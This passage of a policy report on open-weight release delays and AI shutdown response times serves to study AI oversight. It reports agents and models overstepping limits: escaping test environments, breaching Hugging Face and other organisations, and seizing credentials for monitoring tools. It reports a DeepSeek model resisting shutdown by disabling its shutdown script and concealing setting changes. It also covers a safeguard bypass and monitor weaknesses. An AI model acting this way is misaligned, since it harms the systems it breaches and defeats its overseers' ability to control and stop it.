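Only Mistral reported changing its model because of what it learned during a hosted period. The published version of Large 4 was an upgrade from the October 6 preview, and Mistral said that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve its performance. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company also acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

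The adjustment may not last long. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Mistral produced all of its figures itself, and the rate applies to the model as downloaded, before anyone modifies it to stop refusing.

The upgrade also meant that the preview and the published weights were different models. Users had 23 days with the preview but no time with the final version while Mistral could still shut it down. Further training may well have removed faults, but it could also have introduced some. xAI's first release had a similar mismatch, since the Grok-1 weights were those of the raw model, before the training that turned it into the chatbot subscribers had been using. A rule that counts the delay from the hosted launch has to specify which version's launch it means.

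One of Mistral's findings might have mattered more for loss of control. According to Cybernews, Stock told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to leave its test environment, and that Mistral had expected the attempt and blocked it. Mistral disclosed this when it unveiled the model, so it knew before setting the release date, and there is no sign that it considered withholding the weights. Without a published account of what the model tried to do, outsiders can't judge whether Mistral should have withheld them.

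Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in tests that the British and American institutes ran during its hosted period, but Moonshot still published the weights on the last day it had promised. The company may have been reassured that the model was well behind the best American ones. It had not said in advance that any test result would stop the release.

OpenAI released gpt-oss later than planned. Qwen3 Thinking came out during the delay, which probably made the release easier to justify. OpenAI's tests gave no reason to withhold the model.

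DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro without leaving time for findings to affect the release. Concordia AI published its assessment of an updated version seven months after the original weights came out, when outside testers could tell users about a problem but could not prevent the release.

No developer has publicly said that it withheld a model's weights because the model crossed a written threshold. OpenAI and Meta each applied written rules to an open model, and both models passed. DeepSeek's policy dates from December 2026, so it has had little chance to block a release. xAI has not released Grok 3's weights and has not explained why.

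Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on launch day in 2024. In 2026 it kept Muse Spark as a hosted model and, in August, published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer. According to MacCarthy, it also planned to release the weights of a later version of Muse Spark. A developer that keeps a model hosted from the start does not have to say whether a safety threshold would have prevented it from releasing the weights.

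The lack of announced refusals could mean that no open model has been dangerous enough to withhold, that developers decide early and quietly which models to open, or that their thresholds are too generous. The release dates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### From voluntary releases to a binding rule

There is evidence that hosting a model first and publishing it later is practical. Moonshot and Mistral both did this with large models, published in the month they had announced, and still attracted attention from customers. But both waited only days between hosting and publishing, and the one developer that promised about six months ahead to publish a model seems not to have done so.

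The dates that Moonshot and Mistral announced were deadlines for publishing. A fixed-delay rule instead sets the earliest date, and the developer can wait longer. If a tester finds a problem in the last week, a company that has promised its customers the weights by Monday can't delay the release to investigate without breaking that promise.

The three kinds of rule give very different results for the models in the table. Only Grok 2 would have met a six-month delay counted from the hosted launch. Under that rule, the earliest release dates would have been January 16, 2027 for Kimi K3's weights and April 6 for Mistral Large 4's. If the delay were counted from completion, GPT-2 would probably have met it too.

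A rule requiring a model to trail the best closed model would have allowed nearly every release since Grok-1. The doubtful cases are DeepSeek-R1, which was close to o1, and Kimi K3, if the rule covered web design. Only Grok 2 would clearly have passed a stricter rule requiring a model to trail the best open model.

Mistral Large 4 would have been hard to classify under the stricter rule. Chinese open models score higher on a general index in its model card, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, claimed it was above the Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber". He didn't say which models or tests he meant, so a regulator would have had to run its own tests.

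A capability limit can't be applied to the ten models in the table because nobody has tested them all in the same way for the same dangers.

These comparisons assume that developers would have behaved the same way under a six-month rule. But the rule would give them a good reason to host unfinished models as early as possible to start the waiting period. Mistral did something similar for its own reasons. A regulator could restart the waiting period whenever the weights changed, but a developer that fixed a fault in the fifth month would then have to wait another six, and might prefer not to fix it. Restarting the period only for changes that raise dangerous capabilities would be fairer, but would require new tests after every change.

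Past releases are also a poor guide to the drawbacks of a binding rule. Developers waited when they had little to lose by waiting, as xAI did with an outdated model and Mistral did while training continued. A binding rule would mainly affect releases like DeepSeek-R1, where much of the value came from being first to publish. The benefits are also hard to judge from past releases, because intervals of 11 or 23 days are too short to show how many faults a longer period would have revealed.

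Commey warns that his five cases can't be used to estimate how often developers delay. A sample of ten well-known models has the same weakness, and it leaves out every model that a developer trained but decided not to release. He recommends recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access started, when the weights were published, and when particular groups of users could actually run it. To shut a model down, regulators would also need the date of first internal use and a log of changes to the weights, neither of which developers usually publish.

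Most of the important open models are Chinese, and Washington can't require their developers to wait. The Wire China suggests that Beijing, which has so far favored open weights, may now need to limit them. The day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about how AI was advancing. Ten days later, Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

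## How long it took to find and stop misbehaving models

Moonshot and Mistral hosted their models for 11 and 23 days, respectively, before publishing the weights. Those waits protect people only if someone can find a serious fault and act on it in that time. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long that takes. In most of them, a model under test got into systems it was not supposed to reach, and the public learned of it weeks or months later.

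### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of hacking skill. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first signs of trouble to the spring.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
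| May 12 | Left a first message for other agents on a shared software server | Nothing |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | A team noticed at about this time, but the runs continued |
| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the server | Investigated an alert on June 27 and let the test continue |
| July 4 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline on July 5, rebuilt it and resumed tests on July 7 |
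| July 8 | Reached the internet again | Nothing |
| July 11 to 13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Received an alert and began stopping the test |
| July 20 | | Linked its agents to the attack |

OpenAI first noticed the activity 54 days before responders began ending the test runs, and the June alert came 22 days before. On June 27 the staff on call had already linked the activity to the evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realize that agents were exchanging messages, although another team had seen them do it in May. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

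Outsiders have checked only part of this timeline. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI itself.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone knew who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

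The alert on July 19 concerned strange activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders linked this activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face about them. If the agents had attacked a less watchful organization, OpenAI might have taken much longer to work out what they had done.

OpenAI moved faster once it decided to stop the runs, but shutting down every copy still took ten days, even though all of them were on computers it controlled. Responders began ending the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over a machine that the test environment ran on. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of that involved this family of research models and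 had locked away the weights. It then found one more version that it had missed and shut that down on July 29.

Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, also took part, but OpenAI was testing it without its usual filters. The company says the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. Without those filters, the test was closer to an open-weight release than to a hosted service. A developer that monitors only the filtered version of its model before publishing the weights could miss a fault like this one.

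The slow response may also have affected the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents probed their test systems increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the prototype. Training then reinforced the habit, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in its hacking tests. Stopping a run early can therefore also keep training from reinforcing such behavior.

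### Incidents that surfaced later

On June 18 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the U.S. public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 44 and 74 days later.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach 91 to 120 days after it happened. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Meta made a similar admission about one of its models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May, at least 93 days earlier.

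The figures for Anthropic and Google measure the time until the public found out, and the companies may have known much sooner. Reporting rules might narrow that gap, but the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would start only when a company learned of an incident, so a company that took two months to notice one could still report it on time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, European reporting rules may not cover the research prototype that did most of the damage.

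### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the fastest shutdown of the year, the model had not done anything on its own. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the export-control order that cut off foreign users of both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

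The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that same day, and its other models kept running.

The letter did not explain the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Eighteen days later, the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

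Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same code. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the government stopped a hosted model over an ability that people could already get elsewhere.

The suspension ended in stages. Anthropic officials went to Washington to negotiate, and the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected U.S. organizations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on July 1.

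This was a successful test of the ability to shut a model down. Within seven hours of the letter, Anthropic had withdrawn a model that it describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It repaired the safeguards while the model was offline and then brought it back. Anthropic could not have done this if it had published the weights.

However, the shutdown was worldwide partly because the developer had no way to check its users' nationality. With such checks, it would have cut off only foreign users and kept the model running for everyone else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need these checks.

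Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government published no threshold, had no independent review and offered no way to contest the order. More than 80 security leaders called the suspension reckless because it took tools away from defenders. Krikorian adds that Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code that same week and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed within days. He doesn't claim that either matched Mythos, and CAISI later rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability about level with that of the older Opus 4.6. The suspension could therefore still have kept the most advanced hacking abilities out of reach, but according to Anthropic, the Amazon report had not exposed any of them.

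The two cases went wrong in opposite ways. OpenAI had good evidence of misbehavior in its own logs but let the test continue for weeks, while the Commerce Department acted three days after launch on evidence it did not make public. A rule that relies on a shutdown window needs people who will act on evidence like OpenAI's and a standard for how much evidence is enough.

### Models that were already public

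The publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce child sexual abuse material, withdrew it much as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The withdrawal achieved much less because the publisher could remove only its own copy, and others still circulate.

The DeepSeek case is more recent and concerns loss of control. On October 26, 2026, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI published tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, an updated version of V4.1 Flash. In the shutdown test, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania*, the model solved a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer. At some point it received a warning that starting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. It could accept the shutdown or edit the script.

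When the model received only the warning, it disabled the script in 39 percent of trials. When researchers also told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2.56 percent. The researchers stress that this does not mean the model consciously tried to avoid being shut down. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model also often appeared to recognize that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

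In the test, the model could edit the shutdown script, so the 39 percent is also not the chance that a real shutdown would fail. An operator who ends the model's process from outside, or cuts the power, doesn't depend on anything the model can edit. The result matters more to someone who runs an agent on their own machine and keeps the shutdown script in the agent's working folder. That person also writes the instructions and may not think to include the sentence that made most of the difference.

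In some trials the model changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and later changed them back. Someone who checked only after the task ended might have found nothing wrong.

The weights of this version had been public for nine days when the results came out, and those of the original V4.1 Flash for 47 days. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, dates the updated weights to October 17 and the original ones to September 9. The original's license lets anyone download, modify and run it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Fangcun found that the updated version behaved better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models in several tests, including the one with explicit permission to shut down. Those earlier models included V4 Pro, whose weights had been public since April.

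Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's hosted service from October 4 to 25. The tests began 13 days before the updated version's release date of October 17, so it is unclear whether every trial used the same weights. The tests and write-up together took 22 days. If Fangcun had started on October 17 and worked at the same pace, it would have published on November 8. DeepSeek would have seen the results before publishing the weights if it had waited 23 days, as Mistral did, but not if it had waited 11.

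### The intervals and the developers' delays

| Case | Interval measured | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Launch to shutdown | 3 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Start of the attack to OpenAI's tracing it | 9 |
| OpenAI's June alert | Alert to the first stopped runs | 22 |
| OpenAI's first sighting | Sighting to the first stopped runs | 54 |
| Medicare files | Event to OpenAI's learning of it | 44 to 74 |
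| Anthropic's test breaches | Earliest breach to disclosure | 91 to 120 |
| Google's May test | Event to confirmation | 93 to 152 |

An 11-day wait, like Moonshot's, is longer than only the first two of these intervals. Mistral's 23-day wait is also one day longer than the third. A six-month delay is longer than all seven. But if a rival published an equivalent model after about three months, as the shorter estimates of the open-weight lag suggest, the Anthropic and Google intervals would have taken up all of that time.

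The earlier example assumed a response of 15 weeks (105 days), including 70 days for detection and 28 for a decision. The Medicare case fits that assumption fairly well. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI detected the problem almost at once but took weeks to act on it, so a better rule for handling alerts would have shortened its response the most.

Seven intervals from a handful of companies are too few to average, and they could be too long or too short. Intervals that end with a disclosure probably overstate how long the company took to notice. But a fault that nobody has found yet has no interval, so the list leaves out the slowest cases. Most of the incidents happened in tests, where developers had turned safeguards off and were recording what the agents did, so faults in downloaded copies would probably take longer to find.

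None of these models resisted a real shutdown, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how much time resistance would add. OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for the company's monitoring tool before responders stopped them, and those credentials would have helped a model that was trying to stay hidden.

### New emergency procedures

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 alert was real, so this rule would probably have paused the test two weeks before the attack. The company also plans to define which behaviors require escalation and who may order a pause, and it eventually wants severe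 cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test favors the monitor because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning of the incident, and the next fault may look different.

In one set of trials, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on the same 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of the 40. METR then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses like the one that led to the Fable 5 order. It has promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind.

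Some companies are building ways to stop agents into the tools they use. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. It works on the same principle as Perez's point about revoking an agent's keys. It could also stop an agent running on an open model, if the agent's owner has installed it.

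Axios also describes a proposal that could stop copies whose owners don't cooperate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid license. A government could then stop a published model by withdrawing the licenses of the machines running it. The center says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips. Chips sold before then could still run the model without a license.
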